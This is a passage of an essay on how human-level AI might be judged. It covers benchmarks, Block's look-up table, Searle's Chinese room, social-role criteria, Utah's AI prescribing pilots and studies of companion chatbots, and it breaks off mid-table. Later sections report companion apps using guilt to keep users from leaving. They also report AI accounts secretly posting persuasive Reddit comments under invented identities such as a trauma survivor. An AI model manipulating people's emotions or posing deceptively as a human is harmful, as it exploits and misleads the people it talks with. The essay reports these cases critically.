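Language models scored above 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge by 2019. Several of the challenge's designers later acknowledged that programs had beaten it, but maintained that common-sense reasoning remained unsolved. Programs also came to do well on school science tests. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told *Scientific American* in 2017 that no program could score above 60% on an eighth-grade science test. Two years later his institute's program, Aristo, scored more than 90% on the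 multiple-choice questions of such a test.

The designers were right that these results did not amount to general intelligence. The language models of 2019 were far less capable than GPT-4, which came out four years later and scored only 27% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Solving a Winograd schema requires something like knowledge of the world, but a system can have enough of it to choose between two nouns without being able to plan a journey or keep accounts.

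Marcus's own proposal was more demanding. A program would watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it, such as why Walter White, the drug dealer in *Breaking Bad*, considered having his partner killed. Models that accept video can now do much of this. In 2024 Google demonstrated one that answered questions about a 44-minute silent film. However, Marcus's sample question has become a poor test, because *Breaking Bad* is so famous that a model could answer from plot summaries without watching it. A fair test would need a new programme that nobody had yet written about.

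Marcus came to think that no single test would be enough, just as no single event measures athletic ability. In January 2015 he and his colleagues gathered about 50 researchers in Austin, Texas, to plan a competition of several events. Using several tests is sensible, but it is easy to overestimate how much evidence they add. Suppose a pass on each of three tests has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the tests are independent, passing all three multiplies the odds that a system is human-level by 27. If the same training on web text would lead a system below human level to pass either all three or none, the second and third passes add no evidence, and the ratio stays at 3.

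### Systems built for the test

A companion to the thought experiment about a rat-tracking machine that unexpectedly passes a Turing test describes a school inspector examining a class of 14-year-olds. They compare the factions of the French Revolution, quickly answer questions about prime numbers and play Mozart passably. The inspector is about to praise their all-round education when she learns that the principal knew what she would ask. For three years, the school has taught nothing but eighteenth-century France, number theory and Mozart's operas. The pupils really have learned these things, but she can no longer take their answers as evidence that they know other subjects, such as chemistry.

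The obvious repair is for the inspector to keep her questions secret and change them often. She could also ask for something outside the usual format, such as a video, or move the deadline without warning. In MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting the Rules of Turing's Imitation Game* (2015), Morgenstern suggests testing whether a machine that has mastered one difficult task can then easily learn a related one, which she says would show intelligence. The chess programs of the time couldn't switch to draughts without extensive reprogramming. Her test is harder to prepare for because it measures how fast a machine learns, which Wang thinks is closer to intelligence than skill is.

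These measures work well against a narrow system, but their value is less clear against a language model trained on nearly every subject an inspector could think of. A school that drilled its pupils so broadly that no inspector could surprise them would have given them an all-round education, so at some point the complaint about drilling loses its force. The remaining worry is that the model may fail on problems unlike anything in its training, and a secret question is useful only if it poses such a problem.

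### The right behaviour from the wrong process

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that a machine could answer everything sensibly, for as long as anyone liked, and still have no intelligence. His example is a look-up table for an hour's conversation, which a huge team could in principle compile because people can type only a finite number of things in that time. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats the search after each new remark. Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because people thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies as well as on how sensible they are.

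The list would be impossibly long, with perhaps 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries. Block replies, as Maudlin does, that his point is conceptual, but a machine that nobody can build cannot cause a false pass in practice.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott questions whether the table would be unintelligent. He supposes that scientists have written a working model of a human mind, and that an automatic procedure could convert it into a table of everything it would say in an hour. The table would then be an optimised version of the model, and McDermott sees no reason to credit one with a mind and not the other. This weakens the comparison with a toaster, but behaviour alone still doesn't establish that the table is intelligent, because the case for its intelligence depends on where its entries came from.

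Block also gives a more realistic example, in which a man plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves against the other. His play is real, but it reflects the grandmasters' ability rather than his own. A robot with a hidden operator would mislead people in the same way.

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) makes a different argument about process. The philosopher John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to those he receives, and they are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

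Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand. This is less decisive than Searle thinks, because the critics can say that the man is now running a second system whose knowledge he doesn't share, just as he isn't aware of most of what his brain does. Harnad allows that this is logically possible but finds it far-fetched. Searle says it assumes what the critics need to prove, and neither side has an independent way of settling the matter.

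Another reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to things in the world. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot, receiving symbols from the camera without knowing where they come from. Harnad thinks this answer fails. If Searle receives only the camera's output, he is not doing everything the robot does. If he replaces the camera and looks for himself, he does see. Harnad concludes that the Total Turing Test escapes Searle's argument, although he also holds that no test can guarantee there is a mind behind the behaviour.

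When his critics combine their replies, Searle concedes that it would be rational, "indeed irresistible", to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person over a wide enough range and nobody knew anything more about it. He would withdraw the credit on learning that a program explained all its behaviour. So even Searle treats wide-ranging behaviour as evidence of a mind, though other knowledge can outweigh it.

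Searle's argument is also about understanding, whereas most definitions of human-level AI are about ability. He stipulates that the room answers Chinese questions as well as a native speaker, so a firm could use it to answer its Chinese letters equally well. If "human-level" describes what a system can do, the room deserves to pass a test of Chinese conversation, whether or not it understands Chinese.

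How a system produces its behaviour still matters when judging its ability, because it helps predict what the system will do next. Someone who discovers that the chess player is copying moves from one game to another can predict that he would struggle against a single opponent.

### The same objections to jobs and friendships

These objections also apply to tests outside the chat window. Block extends his machine to the whole of life. Because the senses have limited resolution, a person can receive only finitely many sequences of sensations in a given time, and programmers could in principle store a suitable action for each. The resulting robot would keep a job or a friend as well as anyone. Harnad asks his readers to imagine discovering that nine close friends of 40 years were all man-made, and expects that hardly anyone would want to take away their rights. He may be right, but people would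 react the same way to Block's robot.

A more practical threat is that developers can build a system specifically to pass the test. They can train it on the records of one job, or tune an AI companion to keep people talking. Workplaces are in some ways easier to prepare for than a secret exam, because employers write down their procedures and much of the work repeats.

Variety does more than length to meet this threat. Suppose a lesser system solves 80% of unfamiliar problems and a human-level one solves 98%. Success on a single problem has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If the problems are independent, the lesser system solves 20 in a row about 1% of the time and the human-level system about 67% of the time, so a perfect record has a ratio of almost 60. The percentages are invented, but the ratio grows quickly whenever the problems are really different. A clerk's software that processes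 the same type of invoice for ten years has solved one problem many times, so the full ten years are little more evidence of human-level ability than the first week.

Longer observation also rules out memorised replies, which by Shieber's figures would run out within a minute of conversation. It is much less reliable at detecting outside help. A colleague may quietly correct a system's mistakes for years, and the employer will see only good work. To find out who or what did the work, the employer has to inspect the process. No amount of observation can answer Searle's argument, because he grants perfect behaviour from the start.

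Müller and Ayesh (2012) point out in *Revisiting Turing and His Test* that the more complex and changeable an environment is, the harder it is to design a benchmark for it. A laboratory can give a person and a machine the same 20 problems under the same conditions. An employer or a friend may see a system deal with hundreds of unplanned problems, but will seldom find out how a person would have dealt with them.

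## Taking a person's place in society as the criterion

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong proposed a criterion that relies on this sort of unplanned observation, which is whether the agent could take a human's place in the social network. The commenter meant all the ties that connect people in society, as friends, employees, voters and holders of rights. The commenter thought nobody would have to read an agent's code to apply the criterion, because people already test each other in this way when they deal with each other. They do this continually, and they sometimes get the answer wrong.

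### Four kinds of place

"Taking a human's place" can mean at least four things. An AI system might be able to fill people's roles. It might actually fill them. The people around it might accept it as a colleague or a friend rather than as equipment. Or the law might grant it the status that goes with those roles, such as a vote, a professional licence or the right to own property.

Even among people, the ability to fill a role, acceptance in it and the legal right to it don't always go together. A retired surgeon may still be able to operate but no longer has the role. A man practising with forged medical certificates has the role and his patients' acceptance, but no legal right to it and perhaps little ability. Among the commenter's own examples, friendship depends mostly on acceptance, employment mostly on doing the work, and voting on legal status.

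Of the four criteria, being able to fill the roles is the closest to human-level AI, but like Nilsson's revised employment test, it doesn't specify how to tell whether an AI meets it. Filling roles, being accepted in them and having legal status are easier to observe, but each is only evidence of ability, and anyone relying on it has to argue for how strong it is.

### From roles to abilities

The argument for this criterion is roughly that roles in society draw on many abilities. The people who deal with whoever fills a role continuously judge how well it is done, and they have something to lose if it is done badly. So a system that fills such roles for a long time, without special allowances, probably has the abilities they require.

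Some roles draw on many abilities, but others need very few. Coin machines replaced toll collectors without having any other human skill. Voting can take a few minutes, and holding a right takes no ability. But filling a person's whole place in society takes broad ability. One woman may be a nurse, a mother, a tenant and the treasurer of a choir, and she has to notice when a night shift clashes with a school play. Four specialised programs might each take over one of her roles without any of them having her range of abilities. The argument therefore works only if a single system fills many different roles.

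The claim about continuous judgement is also only partly true. A restaurant owner finds out within days that a new cook is bad, but someone who takes poor advice about a pension may not find out for 20 years. Having something at stake can even make people more lenient, since a manager who persuaded the board to buy a system has a reason to report that it works. People also seldom examine each other's minds. Turing remarked that people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing about whether others do. A customer checks whether the plumber has fixed the leak and takes the rest of his abilities for granted. This is reasonable with people, because their abilities come in familiar combinations, but it is a poor way to find out how broad a machine's abilities are.

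The condition about special allowances needs some care, because people get allowances too. An allowance weakens the evidence of an ability when it replaces that ability. Installing a ramp for a lawyer who uses a wheelchair doesn't weaken the evidence that she is a good lawyer, but having a colleague rewrite all her briefs does.

Help from colleagues can make lasting in a job much weaker evidence that a system is human-level. Suppose a human-level system would last a year in a demanding post 90% of the time and a lesser system 10% of the time. Lasting the year then has a likelihood ratio of 9. If colleagues quietly redo the worst of the work, the figures might be 95% and 60%, and the ratio falls to about 1.6.

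### Hard cases

Six cases show how far a place in society can diverge from ability.

| Case | Able to fill adult roles | Fills them | Accepted by others | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An infant | No | No | Yes, as a child | Yes |
| A hermit | Yes | No | Untested | Yes |
| A person barred by prejudice | Yes | No | No | Sometimes denied |
| A company | Only through its staff | Some | Yes | Yes |
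| A capable AI kept unreleased | Yes | No | Untested | No |
| An AI that people adapt to | No | Some | Yes | No |

Neither acceptance nor legal status depends on what someone can do. An infant has rights, and people who love it, before it can do anything useful. Adults give it these because of what it is and what it will become. A company can own property, sign contracts and sue, although its staff do all the thinking. Legislators treat companies as persons because it is convenient. They could do the same for an AI system, perhaps so that injured customers had someone to sue, but this status would not be evidence of what the system could do.

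A hermit and an unreleased AI system can both have abilities that nobody sees. The hermit can choose to look for work, but the AI system can't take a place in society unless its developers release it. Its absence from society is therefore very weak evidence that it lacks ability, especially if the developers have commercial or safety reasons for holding it back.

The criterion also wrongly fails people whom prejudice keeps out of roles they could fill, but formal tests are not obviously better. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reviews the criticism that human intelligence tests are racist and ableist. For example, teachers' expectations affect test-takers from different groups differently, and standardised tests do not measure how disabled people perform in a broader social setting. A role may reveal an ability that such a test misses, but only if others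 let the person take the role.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that intelligence is partly an evaluative concept, because people who call behaviour intelligent are usually approving of it. Similarly, anyone who applies the social criterion has to decide which roles matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's definition of AGI, which focuses on economically valuable work, assumes that other work is less valuable. The commenter's list is better in this respect, since it includes friends and voters as well as employees.

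The most likely false pass in practice is an AI that takes a person's place because people have adapted to it. Some warehouse robots navigate by floor markers in areas closed to people. They do work that people used to do, but only because someone rebuilt the workplace around them. Changes in how people talk can also make it easier for a machine to pass a conversation test. The LessWrong commenter thought that machines had already met Turing's forecast for the imitation game, partly because computers had become smarter and partly because human conversation had become dumber. To compensate, the commenter suggested an hour of questioning instead of five minutes.

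When people adapt to a program gradually, the change is hard to spot. If customers learn to put their questions in the form that a support program handles best, its success rate will rise even though the program hasn't changed. One way to check for this is to test the program with customers who have never used it.

### Does acceptance make a machine intelligent?

The views described so far treat acceptance as evidence of something else. Some philosophers think acceptance is part of intelligence itself, and they trace the idea to Turing.

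Besides his forecast for the imitation game, Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people would be able "to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". He was about half right, and somewhat early. People now casually say that a chatbot is thinking while they wait for its answer, and nobody objects, but anyone who says it seriously in an argument about minds can still expect to be contradicted, as Maudlin's comments on language models show.

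The philosopher Shlomo Danziger considers this forecast central to Turing's view. On his reading, a machine is intelligent if human society would see it as intelligent, and no further inquiry is needed. Doing well in the imitation game would eventually cause people to see machines as intelligent, but it does not itself make a machine intelligent.

Diane Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, rejects this reading. Turing called it absurd to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll, and he often mocked the public's attitude to machines. He also complained that whenever a machine did something clever, people would say that they wouldn't call it thinking. Proudfoot concludes that he could hardly have meant the game as a way to persuade them. The point about the poll is strong, since it shows that Turing was predicting public opinion without treating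 it as the standard. The point about the complaint is weaker, because Turing did expect educated opinion to accept eventually that machines can think.

Proudfoot does think that Turing gave the observer a role. In a report from 1948 he called intelligence an "emotional concept", and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends "as much by our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Proudfoot compares this with theories of colour on which an object is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent. The version Proudfoot attributes to Turing can be stated as follows:

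A computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game.

In this wording, "if" makes success only a sufficient condition. "In the actual world" excludes giant look-up tables that nobody could build. "Average" excludes experts on machines, and "unrestricted" lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. The game also controls for people's habit of seeing minds in machines. Turing noticed this habit when he played chess against a "paper machine", a person following written rules, and had a definite feeling of competing with something alive. Proudfoot argues that because the game includes both a human and a machine, the habit should affect the interrogator's view of both equally over enough trials.

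Even on this theory, acceptance in ordinary life is not the relevant response. A man who has grown fond of his chatbot knows that it is a machine, has no human player to compare it with, and may not want to find out that he is wrong. In *Turing's Three Senses of 'Emotional'*, Proudfoot adds that intelligence depends on the qualities of the thing itself as well as on the observer's reaction.

A response-dependent theory is more plausible for the word "intelligent" than for "human-level". How people feel about a system does not affect whether it can draft a sound contract or diagnose a rash. If society's view were the standard, a change in opinion could make a machine human-level without any change in what it could do.

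The history of women's suffrage is a good reason to distinguish social acceptance from ability. Britain gave the vote to some women over 30 in 1918, and to women on the same terms as men in 1928, but women's abilities did not improve suddenly in either year. Acceptance depends on custom, law and self-interest as well as ability, and custom can stay the same for centuries despite growing evidence against it. Conversely, people can come to accept a mediocre AI system because everyone else uses it.

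This objection is decisive against defining human-level AI by acceptance. It is weaker against using acceptance as evidence, because customs often change with experience. Acceptance is much stronger evidence if people withdraw it when a system performs badly than if they would give it regardless.

### A community as the judge

*Intelligence is not deception* (Pantsar, 2025) proposes a test meant to keep prejudice against machines out of a community's judgement. First, someone introduces an AI system into a human community, such as an online group of mathematicians, without telling the members. The system then takes part as any new member would. Finally, the researchers find out whether the members recognised it as a computer.

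The last stage depends on how the system joined. If it joined alongside human newcomers, the members learn that one newcomer was a machine and have to pick it out. If it joined alone, asking whether it was human would make people suspicious, so the researchers might instead ask the members to rate each other's intelligence. The system passes if they do not rate it below the others. In Pantsar's main example, an AI writes mathematical articles and corresponds about them for a couple of years, and passes if nobody detects that it is an AI.

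Pantsar's complaint about the Turing test is that it rewards deception. His own test still requires a false identity, perhaps with a name, an email address and a university affiliation. But nobody should train the system to pass as human. It should write about mathematics for the same reasons as everyone else in the group, and it would admit to being a computer if anyone asked. (Pantsar thinks that a member who asks is already suspicious, so the system would have failed by then.)

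Judgement by a community's members has clear advantages over five minutes of casual conversation, because they care about the quality of the work, have years to judge it, and can compare it with their colleagues' work. Pantsar expects at least some communities to exclude incompetent members, human or not, because doing so is in their interest. He adds that a system that passed among mathematicians would have mathematical intelligence, but not necessarily any other kind.

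Using detection as the measure, however, can penalise a machine for outperforming the human members, although Pantsar counts its freedom to do so as an advantage. If a system produced an important theorem every day, the members would identify it as a machine within a week, and it would fail in the version where detection means failure. Asking the members to rate each other's intelligence avoids this problem.

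Keeping the members unaware also has a drawback. Pantsar values it because suspicious judges tend to mistake people for machines, but unsuspecting members extend to the newcomer the polite convention that Turing described and have no reason to probe for gaps. The mathematicians would find out whether the newcomer's proofs were sound, but probably not whether it could plan a holiday.

Pantsar had no plans to run the test and noted that it raises ethical questions about false identities and possible harm to the community. For now, real systems enter society openly, and two cases from 2026 show how.

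### Acting in someone else's name

A personal agent connected to its owner's email account and a means of payment can do tasks such as answering an invitation or ordering a birthday present. In a limited sense, it takes the place of a human assistant.

Hardly anyone outside the household has accepted the agent as a participant in society, though. A shop that fills its order relies on the owner's payment card, so even a million successful purchases would mostly show that owners have money and that online shops are easy to use. A friend who replies to its email may believe the owner wrote it. In both cases, the agent is using the owner's place in the social network and has none of its own.

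The owner's behaviour is more informative, because the owner has to deal with the agent's mistakes. At first a cautious owner will read every message before the agent sends it. Suppose that after six months she lets it negotiate with a builder, rearrange a family trip and dispute a bill without checking. If she has good reason to be satisfied with the results, she has learned something about the range of its abilities. But she may have stopped checking because she is busy, or because she now gives it only the errands it does well. An observer would need to know which errands she keeps for herself and how often she has to fix what the agent did.

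### Permission to prescribe

Utah has an arrangement that gives a machine more freedom as its results improve. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. According to Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, an adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles with a phone. In 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

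Physicians supervise the AI less closely over three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve each prescription before the patient gets it. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involved a side effect or that the AI passed to a human. Moving up a stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

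This is a much better basis for acceptance than custom. If the state applies the 95% target to the first 100 patients, a system whose true rate of agreement with physicians is 90% has about a 6% chance of reaching it, while one with a true rate of 95% has about a 62% chance. The target could still be easier than it sounds, because the physicians see the AI's prescription before they judge it and may approve a reasonable choice that they wouldn't have made themselves. The absence of serious adverse events is less informative, because a hundred patients without one is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the company chose acne partly because treating it is low risk.

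Legally, the AI has no place. The parties to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and Nolla (2026) are two state bodies and two companies. The agreement lasts 12 months, relaxes certain rules for the companies, and states that it is not an endorsement. The companies may not use their terms of service to escape liability for harm the AI causes. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription is issued under the licence of a human physician, who counts as the prescriber, and the state can end a pilot at any time for any reason.

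Ordinary language has changed faster than the law. A local news report was headlined *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, and most readers would probably find nothing odd in the wording. Turing predicted this kind of change in usage, and it happened before the AI had shown that it could do the job unsupervised.

The medical profession has been slower to accept such systems than the state has been to permit them. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renewed existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The state offered to go through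 the results with the board as they came in. So neither the board's opposition nor the state's permission was much evidence of what the AI could do.

The acne pilot should produce better evidence, but only about a small part of a doctor's work. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy limits Nolla's AI to low-acuity acne and a list of approved topical medicines, and requires it to hand anything else to a human. A program that could only classify pictures of skin and look up the right cream might meet every target, so even complete success would be little evidence that the system is human-level. The evidence would be much stronger if one system progressed from full supervision to spot checks in 20 unrelated occupations.

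## Friendship and companionship as evidence

Friendship is one of the easiest roles in society for an AI system to enter, because people can befriend a chatbot without anyone's permission. In Utah, by contrast, an AI system needs the state's permission to prescribe acne cream. The strength of friendship as evidence of an AI system's ability depends on what counts as friendship.

### Attachment and relationship

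Only one side has to feel attachment. A child can be attached to a stuffed rabbit, which has no abilities. A chatbot usually has to do a little more for people to become attached to it, such as reply fluently and seem to care.

A relationship depends on what both sides do. Suppose Ruth and Ana have been friends for years. Ruth remembers that Ana's brother has stopped drinking, so she doesn't suggest meeting him in a pub. This takes long-term memory and the ability to notice when an old fact bears on a new plan. The friends also have obligations to each other. If Ruth has promised to feed Ana's cat, she must remember without a reminder, and she can expect a favour in return. When Ana wants praise for a bad business plan, Ruth needs her own judgement and some idea of how Ana will take criticism. If Ruth hurts Ana's feelings, she has to work out what she did wrong, make up for it and behave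 differently next time.

Users of companion chatbots often describe something close to attachment. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises a 2022 study in which users of the chatbot Replika described their relationships with it much as people describe human friendships. They reported emotional support, companionship and a sense that the chatbot understood them. A chatbot can give users all of these without remembering a promise or objecting to a bad plan.

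### The ELIZA effect

People readily see a mind behind a program's simple responses. Computer scientists call this the ELIZA effect, after Weizenbaum's program ELIZA. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. But people with a stronger desire for connection tended to attribute more human qualities to it, such as consciousness, and people who attributed more of these qualities to it also reported that it had a greater effect on their dealings with family and friends. These are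 correlations, but they suggest that how human a chatbot seems depends partly on how much the user wants connection.

Attachment is therefore weak evidence of human-level AI. Users were attached to Replika in 2022, when nobody thought it was human-level. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) cites an even older example, a month-long study in which Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard found that deliberate relationship-building made users like and trust a program more. If almost any pleasant chatbot can win some people's affection, a system that isn't human-level is nearly as likely to win it as one that is.

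### How common the bonds are

Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Using AI as a companion can mean much less than having a friend. Almost half of the Australians with AI companions rated the relationship as high quality, but only 12% of the Poles did, and in most countries medium was the most common rating. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI or using AI made them lonelier.

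Adults give similar answers. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with language models. In a sample of 1,000 such users, 11% said they would rather talk with their AI companion than with friends or family, while 59% preferred friends or family.

Companion apps are popular partly because of how they are designed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt, when users tried to say goodbye. These tactics significantly increased engagement. If a user stays longer because an app made her feel guilty, that is not evidence of the app's intelligence.

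### Changing the warmth and keeping the model

One experiment varied a chatbot's manner while keeping the same underlying model. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a smaller relative of the Llama model that passed the Turing test. They identified a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, then strengthened or weakened it to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions, and the participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

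On scales from 0 to 100, people who used the warmer versions scored 6 points higher for sadness when conversations ended and 10 points higher for feeling understood. They also moved 14 points towards seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool. Their ratings of its helpfulness were only 0.2 points higher, which is indistinguishable from zero, and their emotional and social health was no better after the month. The extra attachment came from the model's manner, so it is not evidence of greater ability.

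Kirk and colleagues also let the model see some participants' earlier conversations. These participants rated its memory of them at 84 out of 100, against 33 for the others, but the model's access to earlier conversations made little difference to their attachment. Participants rated the warmer versions 13 points more personalised even when the model had no such access. A user's feeling that she and a chatbot share a past is therefore poor evidence that it remembers anything.

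People can even feel closer to a partner who never reads what they write. For *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students take turns with an online partner answering eight questions, which were either small talk or more personal. Either real people or PaLM 2, an older Google model playing fictional students, had written the partner's answers in advance, and the software added pauses to make the exchange seem live.

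When students believed their partner was human, they felt closer to it after PaLM 2's answers to the personal questions than after human answers, with averages of 4.48 and 3.85 on a nine-step scale, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. This may be because PaLM 2 disclosed more about its invented characters than the real people did about themselves. Small talk produced no significant difference. In the personal conversations, telling students that their partner was an AI lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, but those students still felt about one point closer at the end than at the start.

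Eight stored answers, far fewer than in Block's look-up table, were enough to create some closeness, but only because the students could not ask follow-up questions.

### Empathy on the page

Language models are very good at writing a single sympathetic message. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked people to imagine situations such as a father's death and to choose whether a human or an AI would respond. In three experiments with 152, 196 and 195 participants, people chose the human 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, but they rated the AI's responses higher.

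The size of the AI's lead depended on who wrote the human responses. On a seven-point scale, GPT-4o's responses scored 0.8 to 0.9 points higher than those of undergraduate research assistants. The lead fell to about 0.2 points in the third experiment, where the human responses came from trained crisis responders and from other people whose responses earlier raters had found highly empathetic. Participants in the first two experiments also thought the AI had put more effort into its responses, although it can write one in seconds.

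People rate identical messages as more empathic when they believe a human sent them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this result from nine experiments with 6,282 participants. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* describes a comparison of replies to medical questions, in which the average empathy score was 3.25 for a chatbot and 2.60 for physicians, a gap of 0.56 standard deviations. The highest scores went to chatbot replies that people thought a physician had written.

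On this evidence, AI can write consoling messages at least as well as ordinary people can. But a friend must also know when consolation is the wrong response, and raters cannot judge that from a single message.

### Giving as well as receiving

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how its researchers randomly assigned 296 new students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that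 AI companions may not give people the chance to offer support.

That would be an important gap in the relationship, but it wouldn't necessarily mean the system lacks ability. A very capable system might have no troubles that a first-year student could help with.

Longer studies give a mildly negative picture of companion use. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot platform Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. More social use of chatbots was associated with less time spent with people in person (standardised coefficients of −0.14 to −0.17) and, through that, with very slightly lower well-being (about −0.02). The study was observational, and nearly two-thirds of the users did not complete the second survey. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues,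 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and heavier users ended up slightly lonelier. But participants chose how long to use it, and no group went without AI.

Better evidence about cause comes from an experiment in which people stopped using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness (a coefficient of −0.10) and led people to see more of others in person. Most participants had used AI mainly for practical tasks, and during the break they asked other people for help instead. So AI had taken over part of what friends and colleagues do for each other, even for users who didn't think of it as a friend, though a good manual can do that too.

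### Taking part in secret

People judge a partner differently once they know it is a machine, which is one reason not to tell them. Pantsar's proposed test and Harnad's story of a year of emails both rely on secrecy. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The team used dozens of accounts and also did not tell the forum's members that the comments were written by AI.

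The team counted "deltas", the symbols that posters award to commenters who have changed or seriously challenged their view. The Decoder reports that the AI accounts received 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about one for every 13. This count measures persuasion in individual threads, but it doesn't show whether members came to know and trust any of the accounts, or would have identified them as machines if asked.

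The AI accounts also had help from the researchers, who reviewed the comments before posting them, as Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor. Someone who changed their mind after reading such a comment may have been moved by the false experience rather than the argument.

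The main ethical objection was that nobody on the forum had consented. "People do not come here to discuss their views with AI," the moderators wrote in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). They added that OpenAI had studied persuasion using the forum's data without experimenting on unwilling people. The researchers decided not to publish their results. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning.

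The objection is even stronger for friendship. Someone who unknowingly debates a bot loses some time and perhaps some trust in the forum, but someone who confides for a year in a bot they believe is a human friend may lose what felt like a close friendship when the researchers tell them the truth.

### Judging friends by behaviour

People judge their human friends by behaviour too. Nobody has looked inside a friend's head to check that the sympathy is real, so it can seem unfair to ask more of a machine. This is a good reply to the claim that an AI can't be a friend until someone proves that it has feelings. Whether an AI has feelings is also a separate question from what it is able to do.

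A chatbot's kind messages do little to justify treating attachment to it as evidence of human-level AI, because people expect much more of a friend. A neighbour who says "I'm here if you need me" would probably also drive you to hospital, since people who say such things often do them. The same words from a chatbot don't support that prediction. Rating identical messages lower because a machine sent them is unfair as a judgement of the wording, but it can be reasonable as a guess about what the sender will do next.

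### A six-month test

A better test would look for the behaviour that makes a relationship, in people and machines alike. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 adults to keep in touch with a stranger for six months by message and phone. Half get a human partner and half get the same AI system, with no help from staff. To avoid the Zurich team's mistake, the researchers tell everyone beforehand that the stranger may be an AI and that some events will be staged. They arrange four kinds of episode.

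| Part of friendship | Episode | What the partner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | The participant mentions a sister's illness in month one and plans a family party in month five | Connect the two without a prompt |
| Obligations | The partner promises to do something on a certain date, and the participant offers a favour in return | Keep the promise without a reminder and make sensible use of the favour |
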